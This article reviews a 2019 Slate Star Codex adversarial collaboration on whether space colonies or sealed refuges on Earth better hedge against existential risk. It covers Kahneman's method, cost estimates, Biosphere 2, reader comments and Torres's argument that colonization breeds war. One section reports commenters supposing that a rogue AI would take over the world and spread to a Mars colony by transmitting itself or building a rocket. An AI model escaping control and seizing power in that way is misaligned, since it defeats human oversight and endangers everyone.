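# "Should We Colonize Space to Mitigate X-Risk?": a 2019 adversarial collaboration on Slate Star Codex

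## The contest and the question the authors set

*Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* is an essay by two readers of the blog Slate Star Codex, who signed it Nick D and Rob S. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog, published it in December 2019 as an entry in a contest for "adversarial collaborations", pieces that two people who disagree write together. Both authors wanted a few thousand people to have somewhere to survive a catastrophe that destroyed civilization everywhere else, but one wanted to build such places on Earth and the other in space. By the end, the advocate of space had accepted that shelters on Earth would come first. The advocate of Earth had conceded the whole debate because governments can easily shut down a shelter on Earth, while bringing colonists home from another world would cost too much. This argument appears only in the essay's last paragraph.

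### Adversarial collaboration

The term "adversarial collaboration" comes from Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won a Nobel prize in 2002 for work on human judgment. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to produce one account of the evidence that both sides accept. Kahneman wanted a substitute for the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder, which he calls "angry science" in *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge. He complains that critics tend to caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and declare the whole position destroyed.

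Kahneman first tried something better with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, about forty years before the lecture. They disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were both studying. Kahneman would design an experiment and get Treisman to agree beforehand that the result he expected would contradict her theory. The experiment would produce that result, and within minutes Treisman would find a reason why it fitted her theory after all. When she designed a test of his view, he did the same. He concluded that people are much better at explaining a result away once they know it than at foreseeing the explanation.

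Kahneman later published a protocol largely to cope with this. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) advised rivals to design a study together and to name in advance the results that would change their minds, at least somewhat. A trusted arbiter records the predictions and controls the data. Each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the first results. If the rivals still disagree at the end, each writes a separate discussion inside the joint article.

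Their test case was the Linda problem. Respondents read about a woman who studied philosophy and cared about social justice. Most rate it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller. This is an error, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Kahneman held that people judge by resemblance to a type. Ralph Hertwig held that when the question asks for numbers (how many of 100 such women?), the error survives only because some people read "bank tellers and active feminists" as two groups put together, like "friends and colleagues". Barbara Mellers was the arbiter. In the first of three experiments, the error persisted even with a clearer wording that Hertwig had proposed. It vanished with that wording in the second, where respondents judged only one item, and returned in the third, which added five other items. Kahneman,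 Hertwig and Mellers had not foreseen this pattern. Both rivals admitted limits to their claims but still disagreed about the explanation.

A few months later, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) conceded in *Erratum* that the method was not new, since Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had published a similar collaboration in 1988. Adversarial collaborations are still "more the exception than the rule" in science, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), which draws on surveys and interviews with 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 of them.

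Kahneman allowed that rivals in an adversarial collaboration might work towards a joint truth by discussion alone, without experiments, and his favourite case did so. He was a critic of expert intuition and Gary Klein was an admirer of it. They spent six or seven years on a paper that set out three conditions for trusting an expert's hunches. They agreed on the conditions, though their attitudes to expert intuition remained opposed.

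### Alexander's contest

Alexander took up the idea in 2018, in Slate Star Codex's *Call For Adversarial Collaborations*. He kept the pair of opponents but dropped the experiment, the arbiter and the requirement to put on record what would change their minds. The two would instead write a joint summary of existing evidence. He compared the result to a trial, in which the prosecutor and defender together give the jury a balanced view. Each partner would make sure the best evidence for their own side was included and would check the other's facts, and they would argue in private.

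Alexander was not sure the format would work, because people who disagree about large questions might be unable to cooperate on a survey of the field. A commenter called RC-cola-and-a-moon-pie worried that an essay by amateurs might favor whichever partner researched harder and argued better. Alexander agreed that this was a risk. Another commenter, Joel Salomon, thought it made the comparison with a trial even more exact.

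Slate Star Codex's *Adversarial Collaboration Contest 2019* (2019) kept most of the first contest's rules for the second. Entrants had to write as a united front, so if one trusted a study and the other did not, they had to find a description of it that both would sign rather than report the disagreement. They also had to reach a joint conclusion, even if only that the evidence was too thin to decide. Alexander strongly recommended a single factual question, such as whether gun control saves lives on balance, over a vaguer moral one, such as whether guns are good or bad. Readers would pick the winner in a poll, with Alexander's own vote counting for 10 percentage points, whereas in the 2018 call he had kept the choice to himself. Eight teams finished, enough to bring the prize money to $2,500. Slate Star Codex's *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Entries* (2019) lists the essay on space fourth,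 between calorie restriction and gene editing.

Unlike Kahneman's protocol, Alexander's rules did not let the parties go on disagreeing in print, so a pair who wanted to enter had a reason to agree whether or not the evidence had led them to. Nick D and Rob S followed this rule rather loosely. They give one section to colonies and another to shelters on Earth, an unexplained "I" appears in both, and a reader can usually guess which advocate is writing.

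### Existential risk and refuges

The "x-risk" in the title is short for existential risk. The authors use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which describes a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they threaten and how badly, and he separates endurable risks from terminal ones. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but endurable in this sense, because humanity could eventually recover.

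Nick D and Rob S paraphrase the definition more loosely, as anything from the destruction of civilization to the extermination of life on Earth. By Bostrom's test, the destruction of civilization is existential only if it is permanent. This matters for their proposal because the shelters they want are meant to make recovery possible. If survivors elsewhere would rebuild anyway, a shelter might greatly speed up recovery, but the species would survive without it. In the comments, sclmlw, who wrote as an immunologist, imagined a pandemic that killed 98 percent of humanity, leaving about 160 million people plus one shelter of about 4,000.

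The authors call these shelters "lifeboats". The more usual word is "refuge", meaning a protected settlement designed to outlive a global catastrophe and rebuild afterwards. A refuge away from Earth, for example on Mars, is a colony. The authors imagine that every effort at prevention has failed and a few thousand people survive in a self-sufficient settlement, one that can last indefinitely without outside supplies. They preserve knowledge and technology until there are enough of them to restart civilization. Any one refuge might fail, so the authors would like a dozen, scattered across the continents or several worlds.

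All of this depends on the closed system, a sealed habitat that recycles its own air, water and food. Nick D and Rob S use "closed system" and "lifeboat" almost as synonyms, but a habitat can be airtight and still need power, spare parts or rescue from outside. They list partial precedents, including nuclear submarines, Antarctic bases, the International Space Station and Biosphere 2, a giant sealed greenhouse in Arizona, and admit that these do not all match what they have in mind.

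### What the authors take for granted

To limit the length of their essay, the authors begin by setting aside the questions of whether preventing extinction is worth doing and where the political will would come from.

On the first point, the authors assume that the reader values the survival of the species and its civilization. Some readers did not. When the authors wrote that everyone agrees we should try to avoid extinction, the commenter Andaro replied that humanity as a whole is not worth saving.

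On the second, they describe extinction as a coordination problem: everybody wants the danger gone but would rather not pay an outsized share. They expect that a better educated public will press governments into solving it. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's ending, where the advocate of Earth concedes because political will may fail. If the public can make governments maintain their refuges for centuries, it hardly matters how easy a refuge is to close.

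They also agree, with very little argument, that refuges are the best remedy where prevention fails. They want disarmament, disease control and the search for asteroids to continue in parallel, but they turn to refuges because they see almost no way to prevent a gamma-ray burst (a violent flash of radiation from deep space) or "grey goo" (tiny self-copying machines that consume the living world). These are weak examples. Bostrom left gamma-ray bursts off his list of likely routes to extinction because they seemed too improbable. He also described several ways engineers could, at least in principle, prevent an accident with self-copying machines, such as making the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild. He worried more about somebody releasing them on purpose.

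A better case for refuges came up in the comments. Wency suggested that the money might do more good if it were spent on making the catastrophe a little less likely. Randy M granted that prevention does far more good when it works, but replied that a refuge is a hedge against nearly every catastrophe, while a preventive measure deals with only one. The authors never compare what the same sum would achieve if spent on refuges or on prevention.

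These assumptions largely reduce the title's "should we" to the question of where to put a refuge, on Earth or off it. The commenter hnau had expected something else from the title, which may not be the authors' own wording. In his list of entries, Alexander asked the teams to tell him if they were unhappy with how he had titled their pieces. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) addresses the broader question of whether we should colonize space, and so has to consider whether the expected value of the future is positive.

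Still, the narrower question brought the pair closer to what Alexander had recommended. How much a refuge would cost in each place and which catastrophes it would survive there are factual questions, even if they are hard to answer. The authors said their disagreement depended on the costs and benefits of each kind of refuge and the chance of raising the money for it.

### The risk chart

To weigh the benefits of colonizing space, the authors needed some idea of which catastrophes were likely. Near the start of the essay, they plotted each one on a chart. One axis showed how likely the event was, apparently within about 200 years, and the other showed how likely it was to end civilization if it happened. Points closer to the top right were of greater concern. The chart had no source, and its likelihood scale ran up to 10 without a unit. The authors warned in the text that nobody can determine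 the true risk of any of these scenarios.

Readers took the points for probabilities anyway. One, who signed as "a reader", read the chart as giving nuclear war a probability of about 95 percent and thought this far too high, since two close calls in seventy years would mean only about six in 200. AnthonyC replied that the figure was not so strange. Counting two close calls and one actual use of the bomb, a crisis ends in nuclear use about a third of the time, so six crises would give a 91 percent chance of at least one use. But as Ttar pointed out, that is the chance of any nuclear use at all, and the one use counted, at the end of the Second World War, did not threaten the species.

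Other points on the chart were harder to defend. By dionisos's reading, the chart gave a gamma-ray burst a 2 percent chance in 200 years, which works out to a hundred bursts every million years. Dacyn suggested that the 2 percent might express doubt about our models instead of a steady rate. Loris jokingly treated the scale as a count of expected events and got three pandemics, nine and a half nuclear wars and about a 50 percent chance of an asteroid impact. Even if 10 on the scale means certainty, the chance of an asteroid impact is still roughly 5 percent. Bostrom reported that a body a kilometre or more across, about the smallest that could cause extinction, hits the Earth once every half a million years. That is a 0.04 percent chance over 200 years, less than a hundredth of the chart's value.

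The author who drew the chart and argued for refuges on Earth replied in the comments as souleater. Souleater wrote that many of the risks had little or no hard data, so the points showed how concerned the pair were along the two axes and were not percentages. Souleater had not foreseen the confusion, and would otherwise have reworked the chart or left it out.

Plotting concern is reasonable, since Bostrom's own probabilities are subjective estimates. He offered his ranking of extinction scenarios as a basis for discussion, but he gave reasons for taking each one seriously and put no numbers on the ranking. By souleater's account, the two collaborators realized that a colony would protect against more risks than a refuge on Earth, and they considered likelihoods to work out what the extra protection was worth. The larger problem is that if the points are not probabilities, the essay estimates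 the cost of both kinds of refuge but not the benefit. The commenter hnau complained that the authors had not tried even a rough estimate. hnau added that the two risks nearest the top right corner do little to help choose between Earth and space, because a rogue AI would go on to Mars and a nuclear war would most likely leave survivors on Earth.

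## Refuges on Earth or colonies in space

### The case for colonies

The advocate of colonies argued mainly that distance would protect them. A pandemic on Earth would have trouble reaching Mars, and a ruined climate on Earth would not affect it. An asteroid could kill everyone on Earth without harming the colonists, so asteroids would have to hit every settlement to cause human extinction. Nick D and Rob S added that Mars is out of range of existing nuclear weapons and that a colony would probably be a low-priority target in a nuclear war.

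A space colony's distance from Earth also works as a quarantine. The commenter John Schilling, a professional rocket scientist, pointed out that anyone arriving on Mars would have spent about six months in transit. A refuge on Earth would have to impose the same isolation by policy. The advocate of Earth wanted people to rotate through a refuge in good times and seal it only in an emergency, but a disease that spreads before causing symptoms could already be inside by then.

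The collaboration also suggested that a colony could serve as a research base, attract tourists, manufacture materials in zero gravity if it was in orbit, or house very rich pensioners, who would find the lower gravity easier on their bodies. It doubted that any of this would pay for a colony. In the comments, sclmlw suggested mining asteroids for platinum. Schilling replied that a thousand tons of good ore contain about ten kilograms of platinum. Pushing an asteroid of that weight towards Earth would take roughly as much energy as hauling the ore the length of the Trans-Siberian Railway, and the asteroid would still need to be slowed down at the end.

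But a colony doesn't have to make money if people want one anyway. The commenter inhibition-stabilized noted that space colonies, unlike refuges on Earth, already had many people working towards them. Schilling thought that Antarctica was the right place for a refuge, but that whoever settled space for other reasons should harden some of the settlements against catastrophe. The protection would then cost only as much as the hardening.

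### The case for Earth

The advocate of refuges on Earth argued that they would be cheaper, that there could be many of them, and that nobody would have to die if something went wrong. Countries would apply to a UN committee for grants and build to their own designs, so that a single design flaw could not ruin every refuge.

The main evidence was Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse of about three acres where eight people lived for two years from September 1991. Over 16 months the oxygen in the air fell from 20.9 percent to 14.5 percent. The crew had trouble climbing stairs and doing basic arithmetic, and the staff outside eventually brought in liquid oxygen and pumped it into the building. The oxygen fell because the soil contained too much peat and compost, which fed bacteria that used up oxygen and gave off carbon dioxide. Without wind to strengthen them, the trees could not hold up their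 own weight.

On Mars, the crew would have had to solve these problems with what it had. An Earth refuge could get outside help, but only until the catastrophe. If the oxygen ran low a year later, there might be nobody left to deliver more. The advantage of Earth is that builders can find such faults and fix them cheaply before a catastrophe. The commenter Mark V Anderson imagined refuges starting this way, as a series of experiments in which people sealed themselves in for two years at a time.

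The authors concluded that a reliable closed system on Earth was a necessary first step towards a city on Mars. Schilling disagreed because Mars has trillions of tons of air, water and useful minerals. If oxygen ran low, colonists could process another hundred tons of Martian air. He thought the insistence on complete closure at Biosphere 2 had set back popular understanding of life support by a generation.

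This is a good objection to treating Biosphere 2 as a rehearsal for Mars, but it does little to show that Mars is a good site for a refuge. The Martian atmosphere is mostly carbon dioxide, so the colonists would depend on the plant and its spare parts. A refuge on Earth could also draw on its surroundings after most catastrophes, and it could keep far larger stores. Schilling himself suggested burying an extra fifty thousand tons of anything the residents might run short of.

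### What each would cost

"Should We Colonize Space to Mitigate X-Risk?" estimates that an Earth refuge would cost about $250,000 per family. The estimate is based on the world's largest office building, which cost $1 billion in today's money and has enough floor space to give 4,000 families a two-bedroom home each. The report says that a refuge would also need food, energy and medical facilities, but $1 billion divided by 4,000 is exactly $250,000, so the estimate includes nothing for these or for making the building airtight. William Dempster, the chief engineer of Biosphere 2, had warned the collaborators that the problem would be "orders of magnitude more challenging" than building a sealed structure if the residents also had to provide their own energy and all the external conditions they needed.

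For Mars, the authors used an estimate by Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX. He estimated that a self-sustaining civilization of a million people would cost between $100 billion and $10 trillion if SpaceX cut transport costs as planned. The authors scaled this down to 16,000 people, or 4,000 families of four, and got $1.6 billion to $160 billion. This covered only transport, and they expected development and construction to cost more.

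Some costs hardly depend on the number of colonists, so a colony with a sixtieth of the people would probably cost more than a sixtieth as much. SpaceX has invested $15 billion in Starship, the rocket it plans to use, according to City AM's *SpaceX IPO prospectus is notably vague on Musk's long-term ambitions*. International Business Times' *SpaceX Will Spend Up To $100 Billion* (2026) reports plans for a launch site costing up to $100 billion. SpaceX can spread these costs over its other business, but sending fewer people to Mars would not reduce them.

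Population size is a bigger problem. SpaceX states on its *Mars & Beyond* web page that a self-sufficient city on Mars will need more than a million people and millions of tonnes of cargo. If that is right, a colony of 16,000 would still rely on supplies from Earth and would fail as a refuge. The relevant price would then be the full $100 billion to $10 trillion.

Even that range looks optimistic at today's prices. SpaceX quotes $100 million per tonne for cargo on its first exploratory missions to Mars, which comes to $100 trillion for a million tonnes, ten times the top of Musk's range. Schilling's fifty thousand tons of spares would cost about $5 trillion to deliver. SpaceX expects costs to fall a long way, but to move a million tonnes for $100 billion, the bottom of the range, it would have to deliver cargo to Mars for $100 per kilogram, a thousandth of the current price. In November 2026,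 Musk's target just for reaching Earth orbit was a little under $100 per kilogram, according to Life.ru's *Маск назвал стоимость доставки груза на орбиту в будущем* (2026).

The schedule has slipped too. In February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX would build a city on the Moon first, because it might take less than ten years, compared with more than twenty for Mars. Ships can leave for the Moon every ten days and arrive in two days, but they can leave for Mars only every 26 months. SpacePolicyOnline's *Musk Embraces the Moon* (2026) added that Starship had made 11 test flights by then, none of them into orbit, and that a self-sufficient city on either world "remains the realm of science fiction". In December Musk hoped to land Starship on the Moon in late 2028 and to make a first, uncrewed landing on Mars in five to six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship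 на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026).

Musk has a financial reason to persist. Fortune (2026) reported that he stands to receive shares worth $165 billion at the June price if he is still running SpaceX when a million people live on Mars. The company's prospectus gave no date for this and cited the need for new, unproven technologies. Nobody knows whether people can have healthy children on Mars, and a refuge could not last for generations unless they can. Aviation Week's *Is SpaceX's Mars Mission Based On An Unproven—And Dangerous—Premise?* calls this an untested assumption on which the whole plan depends.

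### Which catastrophes each would survive

"Should We Colonize Space to Mitigate X-Risk?" contradicts itself about how much protection the extra money would buy. Its case for Earth says that a network of Earth refuges would survive anything a colony would, except a rogue AI or grey goo. But its earlier case for colonies says that an asteroid or nuclear strikes could, at worst, wipe out civilization, including Earth refuges.

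The authors come close to reconciling these two claims when they say that after a large enough asteroid strike or nuclear war, Earth might be nearly as inhospitable as the rest of the solar system, and a refuge would have to be as capable as a colony to survive there. That is reasonable, but such a refuge would cost far more than an office building. An Earth refuge can be as cheap or as protective as they say, but they give no reason to think it can be both.

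*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Seth Baum, David Denkenberger and Jacob Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposed "surface-independence" as the standard for a refuge, meaning that the people inside can live without anything from the Earth's surface. It considered refuges underground, underwater and in space. The collaboration's model refuge is a weak example by this standard, because it stands above ground in Arizona. A buried or undersea refuge would make a better rival to a space colony.

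Nick Beckstead (2015) was more doubtful about refuges in general, arguing in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* that extra refuges would make a difference in fairly few cases. Many catastrophes would leave enough survivors elsewhere, and others would be bad enough to destroy the refuge as well. Submarine crews, government bunkers and isolated peoples already provide some of the same protection. His argument counts against an expensive colony at least as much as against a bunker, unless the colony survives catastrophes that nobody on Earth could.

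Rogue AI was supposed to be one of these, but several readers thought Mars would be no safer. Gurkenglas expected that an AI with reason to take over the world would take over the rest of the universe too, and Donald Hobson pointed out that it could transmit itself to the colony's radio receiver or build a rocket. Schilling gave the colonists slightly better odds, because the signal delay might force the AI to send less capable agents and the colonists would see them coming. But he thought any intelligent enemy would know about the refuges and plan for them. He made the same point about nuclear war. By the time a colony was self-sufficient, he thought, anyone waging war on that scale would have missiles that could reach it.

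That leaves grey goo, which Hobson did expect a colony to survive, and an impact large enough to destroy even buried refuges. A gamma-ray burst, which had helped persuade the authors that refuges were necessary, would hit both Earth and Mars. A colony would therefore add some protection, but only against a few unlikely events.

### The two concessions

The collaboration concluded that refuges on Earth and colonies in space offered very similar protection, with colonies adding a little in certain scenarios but costing much more. The advocate of colonies then conceded that Earth refuges should come first because building in space is so much harder. The advocate of Earth conceded the whole debate "without reservation" because of the abandonment argument alone, which holds that a government could easily close a refuge on Earth, but bringing everyone home from a colony would take billions of dollars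 and votes in several sessions of a parliament.

The two concessions are compatible, since one is about what to build first and the other is about what will last. Together they would mean building refuges on Earth now and relying on space colonies in the long run. The collaboration's only precedent for a closure is Biosphere 2, a weak one because its crew had gone in for a two-year trial.

### Testing the abandonment argument

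The commenter NoRandomWalk objected that the argument proves too much, since it would justify almost any hugely expensive project on the grounds that nobody could afford to undo it. And if parliaments are too fickle to pay to bring the colonists home, they may well fail to finish the colony.

A government could also end a colony by no longer sending supplies, as Nicholas observed, which would be cheaper than bringing everyone back. Aldabra imagined officials announcing that the colony was now self-sustaining, shortly before the communications link went down.

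Once a colony or a refuge on Earth was self-sufficient, cutting its funding wouldn't matter, as the commenter who signed as "a reader" pointed out. This considerably weakens the political argument for a colony. While a colony still needs supplies from Earth, it isn't a refuge, because the supplies would stop if civilization on Earth collapsed. Once it no longer needs them, it has lost much of its political advantage over a refuge on Earth. It would keep some, because people can still walk out of a refuge on Earth and a government can still take it over.

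Alexander raised a more practical objection in *2019 Adversarial Collaboration Winners*, asking why the government couldn't irrevocably give the money to a private foundation with good trustees. This would protect a refuge from budget cuts, though the foundation would still have to obey the laws of the country it was in.

The best reply in the collaboration's defense came from imoimo, who argued that any refuge would take a long time to become fully independent and would have emergencies along the way. On Earth, each emergency would strengthen the case for cancelling an expensive project that couldn't support itself. On Mars, the government would have stranded citizens to look after, and the public would be unlikely ever to support letting them die, so the government would keep paying until the colony could manage alone.

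This answers Nicholas fairly well, at least for a democracy that can still afford the flights. It also means the colony's political support depends on its residents being in danger. Dacyn asked whether it was ethical to commit a government in this way, and whether supporters would have to hide their motives. The reply is weaker for the Moon, where SpaceX now intends to build first. The Moon is two days away, so rescuing the colonists and closing the colony would both be easier there than on Mars.

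Even if the reply is right and colonies do last longer, that wouldn't settle the debate, because a refuge protects people only if somebody builds it, it is still running when the catastrophe comes, and it can then survive alone. The chance of protection is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

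| | Built | Still running | Survives alone | Chance of protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuge on Earth | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Colony | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.018 |

In this example, the Earth refuge is more than six times as likely to protect anyone, although the colony is three times as likely to be still running. Even a colony that was certain to last would score only 0.02. Because no chance can exceed 1, the colony's advantage in durability is at most 1 divided by the Earth refuge's chance of still running, or about 3.3 here, while the Earth refuge is ahead by a factor of 20 on the other two chances combined. If no Earth refuge could survive the catastrophe, the last of the refuge's three chances would be zero, and the colony would come out ahead however small its score.

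The advocate of Earth could answer that 0.3 is too generous. With the other numbers unchanged, the colony comes out ahead if the Earth refuge has less than a 4.5 percent chance of still running, which is quite possible over a long enough period. A refuge with a 2 percent chance of closing each year has about a 30 percent chance of lasting 60 years and less than a 5 percent chance of lasting 150.

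But the authors wanted about a dozen refuges, run by different governments. If a dozen refuges each had a 30 percent chance of still running, and closed independently of one another, there would be an almost 99 percent chance that at least one was open. Even at 4.5 percent each, the chance would be about 42 percent. Closures would not be fully independent, because governments might all lose interest at about the same time. Still, a dozen governments would have to abandon their refuges before the last one closed, while a colony that still needed supplies could depend on one government or company.

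## Whether colonies would create new existential risks

Nick D and Rob S treated a colony only as protection and never asked whether settling other worlds might put humanity in new danger. Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk now known as Émile Torres, had already argued in the journal *Futures* in 2018 that it could. A shorter version for the magazine Nautilus, *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), came out 17 months before their essay.

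Some of the essay's readers raised related concerns. The commenter sclmlw worried that a colony with no way home would be more a fork of humanity than a backup. John Schilling, a rocket scientist, expected that anything valuable in space would attract people who wanted to steal or destroy it, and then others who wanted to defend it.

### Torres's argument for delay

Torres begins by arguing that natural selection would slowly turn settlers on different worlds into different species, because their environments would differ. Technology would probably do this faster, as people modified their own bodies and brains. Languages, religions and governments would diverge too. Eventually the inhabitants of one world might be unable to understand those of another, and might even doubt that the others were conscious and could suffer.

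People who can't read each other's intentions find it hard to trust each other. Torres imagines two neighbours. One starts carrying a knife for self-defence, and the other sees it as a threat and buys a gun. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma. It can lead to war even when both sides want peace.

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought people could escape this trap by setting up a "Leviathan", an authority strong enough to stop everyone else from fighting. Torres doubts that any authority could do this across interstellar distances. A call for help from the reported planet Gliese 581 d, about 20 light-years away, would take 20 years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 years to reach the planet.

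That leaves deterrence, the threat to destroy anyone who attacks first. For deterrence to work, the victim must be able to identify the attacker and hit back. Identifying the attacker would be hard among the billions of species Torres imagines. Hitting back might be impossible, since Torres expects weapons such as redirected asteroids and powerful lasers, and notes that defences have often lagged behind weapons. If a world might be unable to retaliate, any neighbour that fears that world has a reason to strike first.

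In *Nautilus*, Torres concluded that the risk of annihilation could rise as humanity spread. Torres went further in the *Futures* paper, calling every second of delay in colonizing space "immensely desirable", according to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions. Torres reached that view by comparing the worst case under each policy and preferring the policy whose worst case is least bad.

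The post points out that the argument may show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, not that one is likely. The war's likelihood wouldn't matter if we judged each option only by its worst case, but that rule gives little reason to prefer staying on Earth, where the worst case is also extinction. The post adds that people who reason from remote but terrible possibilities are the most inclined to strike first.

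### Deudney and the asteroid problem

Torres credited the idea to *Dark Skies* (2020), a then-forthcoming book by the political scientist Daniel Deudney. Deudney calls it "extremely imprudent" to treat colonies as a hedge against extinction. In Gottlieb's summary, Deudney sees six dangers in expanding into space. It would create new occasions for war, turn natural threats into weapons, loosen the restraints on dangerous technology, make totalitarian rule easier, split humanity into mutually alien peoples, and produce hazards nobody has thought of yet. Deudney also describes one strand of the movement as an "expensive suicide cult", which Bowen, a reviewer quoted in Futurism, found less absurd than it first sounds.

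Deudney's six dangers concern the solar system, so his case doesn't depend on what might happen between distant stars. His most concrete example is asteroid deflection, because anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it.

Gottlieb replies that bases around the solar system would also make deflection more effective, because they could reach more asteroids sooner, and that we would have to weigh any increase in deliberate impacts against the decrease in natural ones. This is true, but there is very little natural risk to remove. The traditional estimate for an asteroid that would cause human extinction is about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. If colonies created even a one in 100,000 chance per century that somebody would aim such an asteroid at Earth, the added risk would be ten times the risk that perfect deflection could remove.

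But an attacker would need a suitable asteroid. By Schilling's figures, steering even a fairly accessible one onto a path that crosses Earth's orbit would require changing its speed by about 1,500 metres per second. A rock a kilometre across weighs more than a billion tons, so the attacker would probably have to find one that was already going to pass close to Earth.

Governments could also develop asteroid deflection without settling anywhere, but a colony changes who might use it as a weapon. Unlike an attacker on Earth, someone on a self-sufficient Mars would survive hitting Earth with an asteroid large enough to kill everyone there.

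Gottlieb is less worried about peoples becoming alien to one another. He expects people to modify their bodies whether or not they leave Earth, and thinks distant colonies might even be safer places for dangerous research.

### Whether distance protects or provokes

The replies to Torres and Deudney depend on three questions: whether distance would make worlds safer from each other or more hostile, whether laws could be enforced across space, and how many risks the worlds would share.

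The astrobiologist Milan Ćirković gave the fullest reply to Torres in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019). He argues that aggression is a product of natural selection, and that beings who control their own evolution would no longer be aggressive. This is probably his weakest point, because the first people on Mars would be ordinary humans, and fear can create a security dilemma even without aggression.

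Ćirković's argument about motive is better. Sending an army between stars would be slow and enormously expensive, and the defenders could destroy whatever the attackers wanted. Anyone seeking resources would do better to take them from one of the billions of undefended stars. Zealots could spread their beliefs more cheaply by radio, and Ćirković remarks that religions today rely more on televangelists than on crusades.

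*Thomas Hobbes in Space* similarly argues that isolated colonies would have little to fight over, because they would share no resources and seldom communicate. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Bolivia and Bhutan, which don't go to war because they hardly interact.

Torres could answer that colonies might fear each other even without competing for resources. But such fear depends on weapons being able to reach them. Deudney compares a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". The forum post replies that a bomb's power to obliterate an island doesn't matter if the islands are too far apart for anyone to deliver it. A slow delivery would also give the islanders time to prepare.

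Commenters on the 2019 essay had already argued about how this would work. acymetric thought the only reason nobody had a nuclear missile that could reach Mars was that nobody lived there. TheRadicalModerate replied that a missile might take months to arrive, during which the defenders could keep firing at it, and that every dodge would use up fuel. The missile would also have to get very close to a space habitat to damage it, TheRadicalModerate added, because space has no air to carry a blast.

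Schilling disputed the last part. In a vacuum, a bomb's X-rays hit the target directly and vaporize a thin layer of steel so quickly that the recoil strikes the rest of the hull much like a blast wave. He calculated by hand that the range of this effect is about 500 metres times the square root of the bomb's yield in kilotons, or about 16 kilometres for a one-megaton bomb.

TheRadicalModerate suggested a double hull with a couple of metres of water inside. Schilling didn't think this would help much once the outer hull was moving inwards at several kilometres per second. In his view, a target in space or on Mars was about as hard to protect as one on Earth. Another commenter, pontifex, noted that colonists on Mars would probably live at least five metres underground anyway because of radiation, and that beam weapons could hit incoming missiles.

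Schilling may well be right about what happens when a warhead arrives, but he didn't address the months of warning before it does. That warning also matters for Torres's last step, because a first strike makes sense only if it disarms the victim, and a victim that saw the missiles coming could launch its own before they landed. With only a few inhabited worlds, the victim would probably also know who had fired. Months of flight therefore favour the defender, if the defender can detect the attack.

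A laser attack would come without warning. Deudney suggests that energy beams might cross the inner solar system about as quickly as ballistic missiles cross the Earth. But a commenter on the forum post cited an estimate that lasers are effective only within about one light-second against a target that can react. Mars is well beyond that range, since it is never much closer than three light-minutes. The Moon is only slightly more than one light-second away, and a missile could get there in days, so distance would protect a colony there much less.

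### Whether law can reach a colony

Ćirković's strongest objection is that Torres treats three kinds of colonization as one. Within the solar system, messages take minutes or hours. Between nearby stars they take years or decades, which he considers comparable to the delays in ancient empires, especially if people live longer. The delays become long enough to have some of the effects Torres describes only across the galaxy and beyond.

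The comparison with empires seems generous for the stars but reasonable for Mars. Gottlieb uses Kevin Kohler's analysis of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government can cope if messages take up to three months each way and an army takes up to six months to arrive. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light-years away, far outside these limits. Mars is within them, though only just for the army. But if a revolt began just after a launch window, which comes every 26 months, help from Earth might take 32 months to arrive.

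Being able to reach a colony doesn't guarantee peace with it. Britain could send an army to its American colonies well within six months, but still fought a war with them. Gottlieb expects the first colonies to be extensions of countries on Earth, and asks whether they would become independent violently.

Trade might help keep the peace, though Torres doubts it because nobody can guarantee that distant colonies would trade with each other. An early colony on Mars would be foolish to attack its only supplier, but this deterrent would weaken as the colony became self-sufficient.

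Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, calls colonization humanity's best bet for long-term survival, but says work on governing it has made almost no progress in recent decades and may come too late.

### How many risks the worlds would share

Ćirković also argues that staying on Earth is the greater danger, because its biosphere is a single system that one catastrophe could destroy. This is hard to dispute over the billion years or so that Earth may remain habitable. If the chance of an asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction is one in 100 million per year, humanity could expect about ten in that time. But delaying colonization by a century would add only a one in a million risk from asteroids, so they are a poor reason to hurry. The urgent risks are the ones people create, and a colony might not escape them.

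The philosopher David Thorstad presses this point in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), which examines the idea that humanity is passing through a few dangerous centuries, after which the risk will fall sharply. Settling space is one reason people give for expecting this. Thorstad agrees that it would greatly reduce natural risks, but these are a tiny part of the total. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and the overall risk at one in six. Much of the difference comes from engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, and Thorstad doubts that a colony would escape either.

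He accepts that a civilization spread over many light-years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe coming from another star, but he doesn't expect such a civilization for many millennia. If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, as he assumes for the sake of argument, humanity has an 11 percent chance of lasting ten centuries and about a one in 70,000 chance of lasting fifty. Colonizing Mars would be quicker, though Gottlieb cites an estimate that a colony there would need at least a hundred years to be able to feed a million people.

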